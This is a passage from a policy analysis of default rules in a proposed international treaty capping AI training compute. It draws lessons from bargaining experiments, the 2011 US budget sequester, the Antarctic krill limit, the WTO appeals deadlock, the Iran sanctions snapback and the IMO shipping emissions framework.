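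Models like these can reveal incentives that a drafter might overlook, such as those created by a one-way rule. They can't show how strongly the United States or China would respond to those incentives, and they assume that every party stays in the treaty and follows its rules.

### Laboratory committees

Experiments can test whether people respond to a default as the models predict, because the experimenter decides what each participant gains from every outcome. In *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, Eavey and Miller (1983) tested whether someone with sole control of the proposals has as much power as the school-budget model predicts. The proposer gained a bargaining advantage but could not impose their favourite outcome. A technical body or conference chair with the same control might also have to compromise.

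In other experiments, disagreement cost participants money. *Essays on veto bargaining games*, a dissertation, describes committees that had less money to divide each time a proposal failed, by 50 percent in "urgent" committees and 5 percent in the rest. Committees in which one member held a veto took longer to decide than those without a veto player. *Veto power in committees* (2010) reports the same delay and also reports that members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than those with one. Under consensus every party has a veto, so every party may resist an unwelcome default.

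In *The Dynamics of Distributive Politics* (2006), Battaglini and Palfrey report what they describe as the first laboratory experiment on bargaining in which each decision becomes the next default. They recruited 57 Princeton students for five sessions. Committees of three repeatedly divided 60 units by majority vote, choosing each time between a randomly chosen member's proposal and the previous result. After each round, a die roll determined whether the game continued.

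Results tended to persist. In one version, an equal split could defeat every other option on the menu, and once adopted, it survived 94 percent of rounds. But the students did not defend defaults for strategic reasons. In the two sessions with a short menu of options, 96 percent of 751 votes went to whichever option immediately paid the voter more.

If governments voted as the students did, they would accept any immediate improvement on a painful default and would rarely fall into the trap in Dziuda and Loeper's model. However, the students' interests never changed, so none of them had to decide whether to refuse something attractive now to avoid being stuck with it later. Governments also have staff who plan for such situations, although their leaders may care mostly about the next election.

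In *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, Nunnari (2021) gave one of three players a veto in a similar game. A proposal needed that player's vote and at least one other to pass. The veto player could accept every change in its favour and block the rest. Its share grew over time, though more slowly when the players cared more about the future. Only divisions that gave it most of the money were stable.

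If only one state held a veto, a compute threshold could creep towards that state's ideal in the same way. When two parties on opposite sides each hold a veto, as in the two-party example, neither can move the threshold like this. In Nunnari's theoretical analysis, the veto player also cannot take everything if only players without a veto can make proposals. This is a reason to leave proposals to a technical body or to parties outside MIRI's two-member Executive Council.

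A fixed default can produce better results under unanimity than under other decision rules. As Nunnari recounts, Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2012) had committees divide resources between private payments and a lasting public good, with zero investment as the default in every round. In groups of five, investment was higher under unanimity than under majority rule or when a single member decided. A proposer who needs every vote cannot ignore anyone's interest in the public good. But all the committee members valued the public good, whereas parties to a compute treaty may disagree about whether a tighter limit is a benefit.

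Participants in these experiments play for modest sums, about $30 each in Battaglini and Palfrey's study. They cannot leave the committee, stockpile computer chips in secret or wait for another government to take office. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a voting rule works than of how long a major power would tolerate a default it disliked.

### The automatic budget cuts of 2011

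American politicians tested a painful default in 2011. The federal government was close to its legal debt limit, and Republicans in the House of Representatives refused to raise it without spending cuts. The Budget Control Act, which President Obama signed on 2 August, raised the limit and created a committee of twelve members of Congress, six from each party. Its goal was to save $1.5 trillion over ten years. If seven members backed a plan, both houses would vote on it quickly and without amendments.

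Under the US Budget Control Act of 2011, if Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of savings by mid-January 2012, automatic cuts would make up the difference from January 2013. Half would come from defence, which many Republicans wanted to protect, and half from other programmes, many of which mattered more to Democrats. A single compute threshold can't easily penalise both sides like this, because moving it away from one party's ideal usually moves it towards the other's.

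The committee announced on 21 November 2011 that it had failed. Democrats would not accept large cuts to benefits without higher taxes, and Republicans rejected the tax increases Democrats wanted. Obama promised to veto any attempt simply to cancel the automatic cuts. The cuts were still more than a year away, with a presidential election in between, so each party could hope to bargain from a stronger position later.

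The spending cuts were due at the same time as another default that almost everyone disliked, a tax increase for most households when the previous decade's tax cuts expired at the end of 2012. Congress passed a deal on 1 January 2013 that kept the lower rates for all but the highest incomes. It postponed the spending cuts by only two months. Both parties wanted to spare most households the tax increase, but they had no comparable agreement on what should replace the spending cuts.

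Cuts of about $85 billion for that year began on 1 March 2013. By then, many House Republicans preferred them to another tax increase. The law had exempted Social Security pensions and Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, which made the default easier for Democrats to bear. In April, unpaid leave for air traffic controllers delayed flights across the country. Within a week, Congress let the aviation agency move money to end the delays, but left most other cuts in place.

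In December 2013, Congress agreed to relax the spending limits for two years, and it did so again in 2015, 2018 and 2019. The default brought the parties back to negotiations, but they bargained over how to soften it and never produced the long-term plan it was meant to force. An earlier threat of automatic cuts had worked better. It helped bring about the budget agreement of 1990, in which President George H. W. Bush accepted tax increases he had promised to oppose. But even in that case, Congress had already eased the deficit targets those cuts were meant to enforce, in 1987.

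The failure of 2011 shows that both sides can dislike a default and still not agree. Each must dislike the default more than the concessions the other demands. The episode also suggests that a default should take effect soon after talks fail, and that drafters should be careful with exemptions. If a deadlock over compute stopped all large training runs except military ones, the governments best able to end the deadlock might feel little pressure to do so.

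A compute treaty modelled on the Act would face further problems. The obvious way to penalise cautious states is to permit larger runs, which is the danger the treaty exists to prevent. Drafters would need a different penalty, such as a larger contribution to the inspection budget. American law also made the cuts take effect without further agreement from either party, whereas a treaty would depend on its members to apply the default to themselves.

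### The krill limit

The Antarctic krill fishery is a test case for whether an unwelcome default brings governments to agreement. Krill are small crustaceans that whales, penguins and seals eat, and fish farms use most of the commercial catch. The 27 members of the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) regulate the fishery by consensus.

The commission's scientific assessments support a limit of 5.61 million tonnes a year in the South Atlantic. But the fleet may take only 620,000 tonnes, about 11 percent of that, until the members agree on how to divide the larger amount among smaller areas. CCAMLR's *Fishery Report 2025* (2026) traces this "trigger level" to 1991. It works like a penalty default, since countries that want to fish more must first agree on where to fish. For decades it put little pressure on them because catches were much smaller, with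 only 214,000 tonnes taken in 2010.

A second rule, from 2009, spread the catch across areas. No more than 25 percent of the 620,000 tonnes could come from the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula, and the other areas had their own shares. The members had been extending this rule a year at a time, but in 2024 they could not agree on another extension. The rule lapsed at the end of that season, while the trigger level stayed in force.

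| Season | Antarctic Peninsula, tonnes | South Orkney Islands, tonnes | South Georgia, tonnes | Total, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 153,587 | 184,836 | 85,780 | 424,203 |
| 2024 | 164,641 | 176,789 | 156,920 | 498,350 |
| 2025 | 359,266 | 260,630 | 5,022 | 624,918 |

In the first season without the rule, the catch near the peninsula more than doubled and the fleet reached the trigger level for the first time. The fishery closed on 1 August 2025, four months early. *Record Krill Catch Prompts Early End to Fishing Season in Antarctica* (Tomassoni, 2025) covered the closure a week later, so the year given in CCAMLR's report, 2026, is a misprint. The next season also ended early. *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026) reports that the fleet reached the limit on 12 August 2026, more than three months before the season was due to end.

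Both sides now had a reason to bargain. Fishing countries were losing months of each season, and countries that wanted more protection saw ships crowding into places where penguins and whales feed. At the October 2025 meeting, Norway proposed raising the limit to nearly 1.2 million tonnes, and the EU and others proposed a replacement for the lapsed rule. Mongabay reports that neither proposal won consensus, and that Russia and China again vetoed new protected areas. According to CCAMLR, members also tried to combine higher limits, more monitoring and parts of a protected area near the peninsula in a package to be introduced in stages, but that failed.

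The 2026 meeting also ended without a deal. Heilprin (2026), in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*, cites the conservation campaign Antarctica2030 as saying that the talks closed on 30 October with no revised krill rules and no new protected areas. Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, confirms the failure on protected areas, the tenth in a row. Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026), which reads like a campaign statement, describes momentum for a breakthrough in 2027. Until then, the trigger level remains in place and the fleet is still free to concentrate its catch.

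Two early closures have not produced an agreement, probably because the default was less painful than it looked. The 2025 catch was the largest on record, 25 percent above the previous year's, and Norway and China took 89 percent of it. Their ships lost the end of the season but gained the freedom to fish heavily near the peninsula. Countries that put conservation first disliked the crowding, but they kept a total limit far below the one Norway wanted. To agree, each side would have had to give up a part of the default it liked.

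Fishing companies also reduced the harm themselves. Their industry association told Mongabay that members would keep avoiding more than 74,000 square kilometres of penguin feeding grounds. This helps the penguins but makes the deadlock easier to tolerate, much as the quick fix for air traffic controllers did.

The krill dispute resembles a compute treaty more closely than the budget cuts do, because it involves sovereign states bargaining by consensus over a numerical limit. But the evidence covers only two seasons, and the commercial stakes are much smaller than those of advanced AI. A frozen krill limit also restricts a growing fleet more each year, whereas a frozen compute threshold becomes less restrictive over time.

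Drafters can still learn from the krill rules, some of which expired while others stayed in force. If a treaty's ban stayed in force while its limits on training methods expired, cautious states would value the continuing ban and permissive states would value the end of the limits. Rules that the parties accepted as one bargain should therefore continue or lapse together, so that neither side can keep the part of the default it likes by refusing to negotiate.

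## Can an automatic rule withstand a major power that rejects the result?

The krill fleet stopped fishing when it reached its limit, although Norway wanted a higher one. A compute treaty could face a harder test, because its default rule might set a threshold that the United States or China rejects, and no court could make either country comply.

An automatic rule settles the threshold without needing every party's consent, but applying the threshold requires further decisions, such as appointing officials, paying them and admitting inspectors. A state that cannot veto the threshold may still be able to block one of these. No compute treaty exists to test this, but governments have recently fought over automatic rules in trade, UN sanctions and shipping.

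### Trade rulings without an appeal court

After a government complains to the WTO, nearly every step is automatic. In November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel to examine new American tariffs, and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again, the panel will be set up unless every member opposes it, including Brazil. The same rule, called negative consensus, applies to adopting panel reports and appeal rulings and to authorising retaliation.

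The exception is the choice of judges for the WTO's Appellate Body. WTO members fill its seven seats by ordinary consensus, so one government can keep them empty. Terms last four years, and three judges must hear each appeal. The United States refused a second term to a South Korean judge in 2016 and has blocked every appointment since 2017. The terms of two of the last three judges ended on 10 December 2019, and the body could no longer hear new appeals.

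This also disabled the automatic adoption of panel reports. Members cannot consider a report for adoption until any appeal is over, and an appeal to an empty court never ends. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) describes a recent case in which China challenged American tax credits that paid a bonus to clean-energy projects built with American steel and components. The United States did not dispute that the bonus broke WTO rules, and defended it only as a protection of public morals. A panel rejected that defence on 30 January 2026. The United States appealed on 23 February, so the members cannot adopt the report.

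Naidu, who works for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argues that the quality of a government's legal defence hardly matters when it can always appeal in this way. Other governments have done the same, including Indonesia, which appealed in December 2022 after losing a case the EU brought against its ban on nickel ore exports.

The United States' main complaint is that the judges created rights and obligations that governments never agreed to. In October 2026 it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It has also complained that the judges treated their own earlier rulings as binding, missed the 90-day deadline for appeals and gave themselves permission to finish cases after their terms ended. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted principles that would have met several of these complaints, but the United States did not accept them.

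The complaint has some merit because, under negative consensus, a government that thought a ruling was mistaken could not stop its adoption or correct it later without consensus. Blocking appointments was the strongest veto it had left. A compute treaty that made its thresholds automatic but left appointments to consensus would give a dissatisfied power the same incentive to block them.

On 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed, on behalf of 132 members, to start filling the vacancies. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States again refused. Members have also discussed making panel reports final, which would remove the empty court from the process.

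In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil, Canada and others set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, in which three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each appeal between participants. WTO rules already let the parties to a dispute choose arbitration, so the founders did not need American consent. Japan joined in 2023 and the United Kingdom in 2025. By mid-2025 the arrangement covered more than fifty WTO members, counting each EU country. It had produced two awards, one about Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe and the other about Chinese court orders in patent disputes.

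The arrangement has produced only two awards in five years, but participants have less reason to appeal when an appeal cannot block a ruling. It does not bind the United States, which has not joined. If Brazil wins its tariff case, the United States can block that ruling too by appealing it. A similar side agreement would help a compute treaty even less, because the absent power would still determine the size of the largest legal training run.

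### Sanctions on Iran that returned without a working committee

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, any participant could start the process of restoring the sanctions by notifying the Council of a serious breach. They would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief, which required nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia and China, which could have vetoed new sanctions, therefore had to win a vote to stop the old ones from returning.

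France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief to a vote. Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan supported it, nine members opposed it and two abstained. On 26 September, Russia and China proposed extending the original resolution's ten-year term by six months, to 18 April 2026, and United Nations records show that the vote was the same. Each text received only four of the nine votes it needed, so no veto was necessary. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails at UN* (2025) put the return of the sanctions at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September. That was midnight GMT, so some accounts give the 28th.

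Iran, Russia and China maintain that the UN sanctions never returned, for reasons Sedehi sets out in *UN Sanctions on Iran*. The nuclear deal is annexed to Resolution 2231 and requires a participant to take a complaint through a joint commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board before going to the Security Council. The Europeans started this process in 2020 but did not complete it, and they had once rejected an Iranian complaint on the same ground. Iran also accuses them of negotiating in bad faith and of breaking the deal themselves by complying with American sanctions. If their notice to the Council was invalid, Resolution 2231 expired as planned on 18 October 2025 and the sanctions ended for good.

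The Europeans rely on the resolution's eleventh paragraph. The British ambassador argued that it requires only a notification from a participant (quoted in Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). According to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work, Western members accept that the paragraphs that had suspended the sanctions expired in October, but no others. The wording of the eleventh paragraph favours the Europeans, but the objection about skipped steps is serious, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

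The UN Secretariat sided with the Europeans and restored the website and sanctions list of the committee that oversees the measures, but it could not get the committee working again. All Council members sit on the committee and decide by consensus, even on the agenda, so Russia and China can stop it from listing new targets or examining violations. Sedehi notes that either country can also block the return of the panel of experts the committee needs.

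Both have used these powers. According to Security Council Report, the United States drafted the committee's report itself while it held the Council presidency in March 2026, but Russia and China objected. They could not veto the Council's discussion of the committee, because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes. They lost that vote 11 to 2, with two abstentions, and lost another by the same count in June, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. At the June meeting, Liberia proposed that, for the time being, the Secretariat report on the sanctions.

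The dispute also kept the Council from agreeing on 2026 chairs for its other subsidiary bodies. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that the Iran committee still had neither a chair nor experts in September. Violations are therefore hard to establish. In an editorial carried by VOA, the American government accuses Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 in breach of the restored sanctions, but the committee cannot investigate and Russia denies that the sanctions exist.

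### The shipping rule that never reached its automatic stage

The Net-Zero Framework of the IMO, the UN shipping agency, would set a standard for the greenhouse gas emissions of ships' fuel and charge ships that miss it. In April 2025 governments approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, according to the Center for Zero Carbon Shipping's *How the IMO process works for the NZF*. They planned to adopt it that October under tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent.

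The United States missed the April meeting but campaigned hard against the framework afterwards. Days before the October session, it threatened the framework's supporters with sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (2025). At the session, the United States, Saudi Arabia and others also opposed the default rule and wanted explicit acceptance, under which the framework would take effect only after two thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's tonnage, had formally accepted it.

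Article 16 of MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, makes tacit acceptance the default for amendments to its annexes, but lets the body that adopts an amendment choose explicit acceptance instead. South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* reproduces the text. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that the United States called tacit acceptance a way to stifle debate on an unprecedented measure. Most governments that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance. The IMO's website says that under explicit acceptance "most of the amendments adopted this way never entered into force".

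A few countries would have great power under either procedure. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register ships with 46.5 percent of the world's deadweight tonnage, according to ENGINE's *Ambition won't be enough* (2026). MARPOL counts gross tonnage, a somewhat different measure, but on these figures the three would need only slightly more tonnage from other objectors to reach the half of world tonnage that can block an amendment. Under explicit acceptance, they could stall it by doing nothing. Two academics warned in Lloyd's List's *What are the procedural options for the Net-Zero Framework?* that this could create a "zombie", a framework that governments had adopted but that never took effect.

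Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, so the governments never voted on the procedure. BIMCO, the shipping association, stresses that the meeting therefore set no precedent against tacit acceptance.

An adjournment needs only a simple majority, whereas adoption needs two thirds. Only the 108 parties to the relevant annex could have voted on adoption, so at least 19 of the 127 delegations that took part in the adjournment vote were not eligible to vote on the framework itself.

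The framework might have failed even without the delay. ENGINE counts 15 countries that supported it in April but voted for the delay, and ten that supported it in April but abstained. If all 25 had joined the 49 opponents of delay in voting for adoption, and the other 42 supporters of delay had voted against, the framework would have won about 64 percent of the vote, just short of the two thirds it needed. This is a rough estimate, because some of the 42 may not have had a vote on adoption.

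The IMO had announced that the session would resume after 12 months, but resuming it also required a decision. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) explains that the regular environment committee had to confirm the date but used the reserved day for its own talks instead. On 4 December 2026, governments deferred adoption for a second time, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

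The delay has also weakened the rule. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes a new outline that drops the framework's two levels of target, at least at first, and does not specify the targets themselves. It would also let companies meet their obligations by investing in projects that earn them a return. The measures would start in 2029 at the earliest, instead of 2027.

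The head of the IMO, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote, arguing that forcing one could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, since governments had left important matters for later, including how to spend the money the framework would raise. Even if adopted, the framework would have depended on its opponents' cooperation at several further meetings.

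### Where each rule was open to attack

| Dispute | What is automatic | What still needs a decision | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | Setting up panels and adopting reports | Appointing appeal judges | A losing state can stop adoption by appealing |
| Iran | The return of sanctions after 30 days | The committee's agenda, reports and experts | The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as restored, but nobody oversees them |
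| Shipping | Entry into force once governments adopt a rule | Adoption, the acceptance procedure and the date of the session | No adoption |

Delay favored opposite sides in the two cases, which explains much of the difference. Once the Europeans had given notice, the 30 days ran whether or not the Council met, so Russia and China needed nine votes to get more time. The shipping framework could not take effect until it was adopted, so its opponents only had to postpone the vote.

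A compute treaty can copy the Iranian design by putting the date of each new threshold in the treaty text, whether a schedule or a formula sets the threshold. This doesn't work with tacit acceptance if a conference must first adopt the new threshold, because the parties could then keep the old one by passing a motion to adjourn.

### Making the supporting steps automatic

In MIRI's draft, the United States or China could hold up several supporting steps, including the technical body's budget and the appointment of its head. The table lists possible fallbacks for when the two countries disagree. These draw on the three disputes, and no AI proposal appears to contain them.

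| Step | Who can hold it up | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the head of the technical body | Either Council member | The next person on a list agreed at signing takes over |
| Adopting the budget | Either Council member | The last budget continues and grows by a fixed percentage |
| Publishing the new threshold | Either Council member | The head publishes it unless both members object |
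| Hearing a challenge | Whoever appoints the judges | The new threshold applies meanwhile, and the challenge lapses if no judge is available |
| Admitting inspectors | The host government | The other parties stop exporting chips to that country without a vote |

The treaty itself has to contain these fallbacks. The WTO Appellate Body let its judges finish cases after their terms ended, but it relied on its own working rules to do so, and this became one of the United States' complaints. A government would find it harder to call a fallback an abuse after ratifying it.

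Whether a new compute threshold applies while a state challenges it may matter most. WTO panel reports have no effect while an appeal is pending, so an empty court always favours the losing side. If the new threshold applied during a challenge, a state that objected to it would want judges in office, but a mistaken threshold would bind everyone until the judges ruled. That is acceptable when the mistake only delays a training run. A treaty should not let a disputed increase take effect during a challenge, because nobody can undo a dangerous run.

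The Iran dispute also shows that a treaty needs to settle who decides whether an automatic rule has taken effect. Resolution 2231 had one provision that restored sanctions and another that ended the arrangement on a fixed date, and governments disagree about which took effect. Russia also argued that the UN Secretariat should not take sides. A compute treaty could name an official whose published finding stands until a tribunal overturns it. Such a finding is easier to make when the threshold drops on a fixed date than when the change depends on a party's breach.

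A continuing budget does not help much if the largest contributor stops paying, so the technical body would also need a reserve. The budget has to grow because inspectors must look for smaller clusters as training methods improve.

Inspections are the hardest step to protect. A treaty cannot physically force a country to admit inspectors to a data centre, and New START's inspections stopped while the treaty was still in force. It can only attach consequences to a refusal. MIRI's draft already does this for supervised runs, which need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. If China withdrew its inspectors, nobody could legally start such a run, including Chinese developers.

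### Keeping members from switching the rule off

MARPOL lets governments choose the acceptance procedure for each amendment when they already know what the amendment contains, so the choice becomes another vote on the amendment. Lloyd's List reports that nobody had questioned tacit acceptance for the framework until the week of the adoption meeting. A compute treaty should fix the procedure in its main text, with no option to change it for a particular threshold. It should also require at least as many votes to suspend the default as to adopt a new threshold, and prevent an adjournment from changing the date a threshold takes effect.

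A default that is hard to amend is also hard to correct. If scheduled cuts outpace the improvement in methods, most parties may have good reasons to want a slower schedule. Drafters could allow such changes but delay them. If an amendment to the default rule took effect only after two years, governments could correct a bad rule but could not use the amendment to escape the next threshold. The delay would also mean two more years of unnecessary cuts. The American constitution similarly delays changes to congressional pay until after the next House election.

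These protections matter most in a treaty with many voting parties. In MIRI's two-member Council, neither country could suspend the default without the other's agreement, unless the drafters let either one halt the schedule alone.

### Blocking compared with leaving

Closing every gap that lets a major power block a result may be unwise, because the power can still leave, and leaving damages a treaty more than blocking does. The United States has kept the WTO's appeals system disabled for almost seven years, but it still attends meetings, answers complaints and reports on its compliance with older rulings. Panels still hear cases, and governments still negotiate over the results. In November 2026, for example, China and Türkiye asked for more time to settle a dispute over electric cars before the members considered the panel's report. The Iran deal suffered more when the United States withdrew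 in 2018. Iran began to reduce its commitments about a year later, and the deal never recovered.

The two-party example shows when the argument holds. The permissive party, whose ideal ban is 10^25 FLOP, again regards withdrawal as no worse than a threshold two units away. Suppose that if it blocks a new number, the old ban stays at 10^24 and the party loses 0.2 units in reputation. The table shows the party's losses after two years, when drift has raised the frozen ban's effect to 10^24.95. Thresholds are in FLOP at starting efficiency.

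| What the automatic rule does | Cost of complying | Cost of blocking | Cost of leaving | If it can block | If it cannot block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the ban's effect at 10^24 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 2.0 | It blocks | It complies |
| Tightens the effect to 3.2 × 10^22 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | It blocks | It leaves |

The party blocks whenever it can, because drift makes blocking more attractive every year. Once it can no longer block, it complies if the rule only offsets drift, but withdraws if the rule tightens the threshold much further. In the second case, a ban with a frozen threshold would have been better than no ban. Drafters who remove the opportunities to block should therefore also limit how far the automatic rule can tighten the threshold. To set that limit, they would have to guess how much each government dislikes withdrawal, which can change with an election.

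Blocking a lower compute threshold is more dangerous than blocking a trade ruling, because it keeps larger training runs legal and a single one could be catastrophic, whereas a subsidy left in place costs the injured country money. The blocking state also keeps the benefits of membership, such as easier access to AI chips under MIRI's draft. Withdrawal requires notice, which warns the other parties, but obstruction can look like an ordinary legal disagreement for years.

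Defenders of the Iranian mechanism reply that it did what its drafters intended, because the sanctions returned in law over the objections of Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council. The EU and the United Kingdom restored their own measures within days. Western governments can now insist that every UN member has a duty to enforce the arms embargo, and Russia and China have lost each vote on the question. Without the automatic rule, either country could have vetoed new sanctions.

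The reply is sound but limited. A lower compute threshold that took legal effect would also give willing governments a basis for refusing chips, cloud services or data-centre space to anyone who exceeded it. But like other pressure through the chip supply, those refusals would restrain countries that import their chips far more than they would restrain China or the United States.
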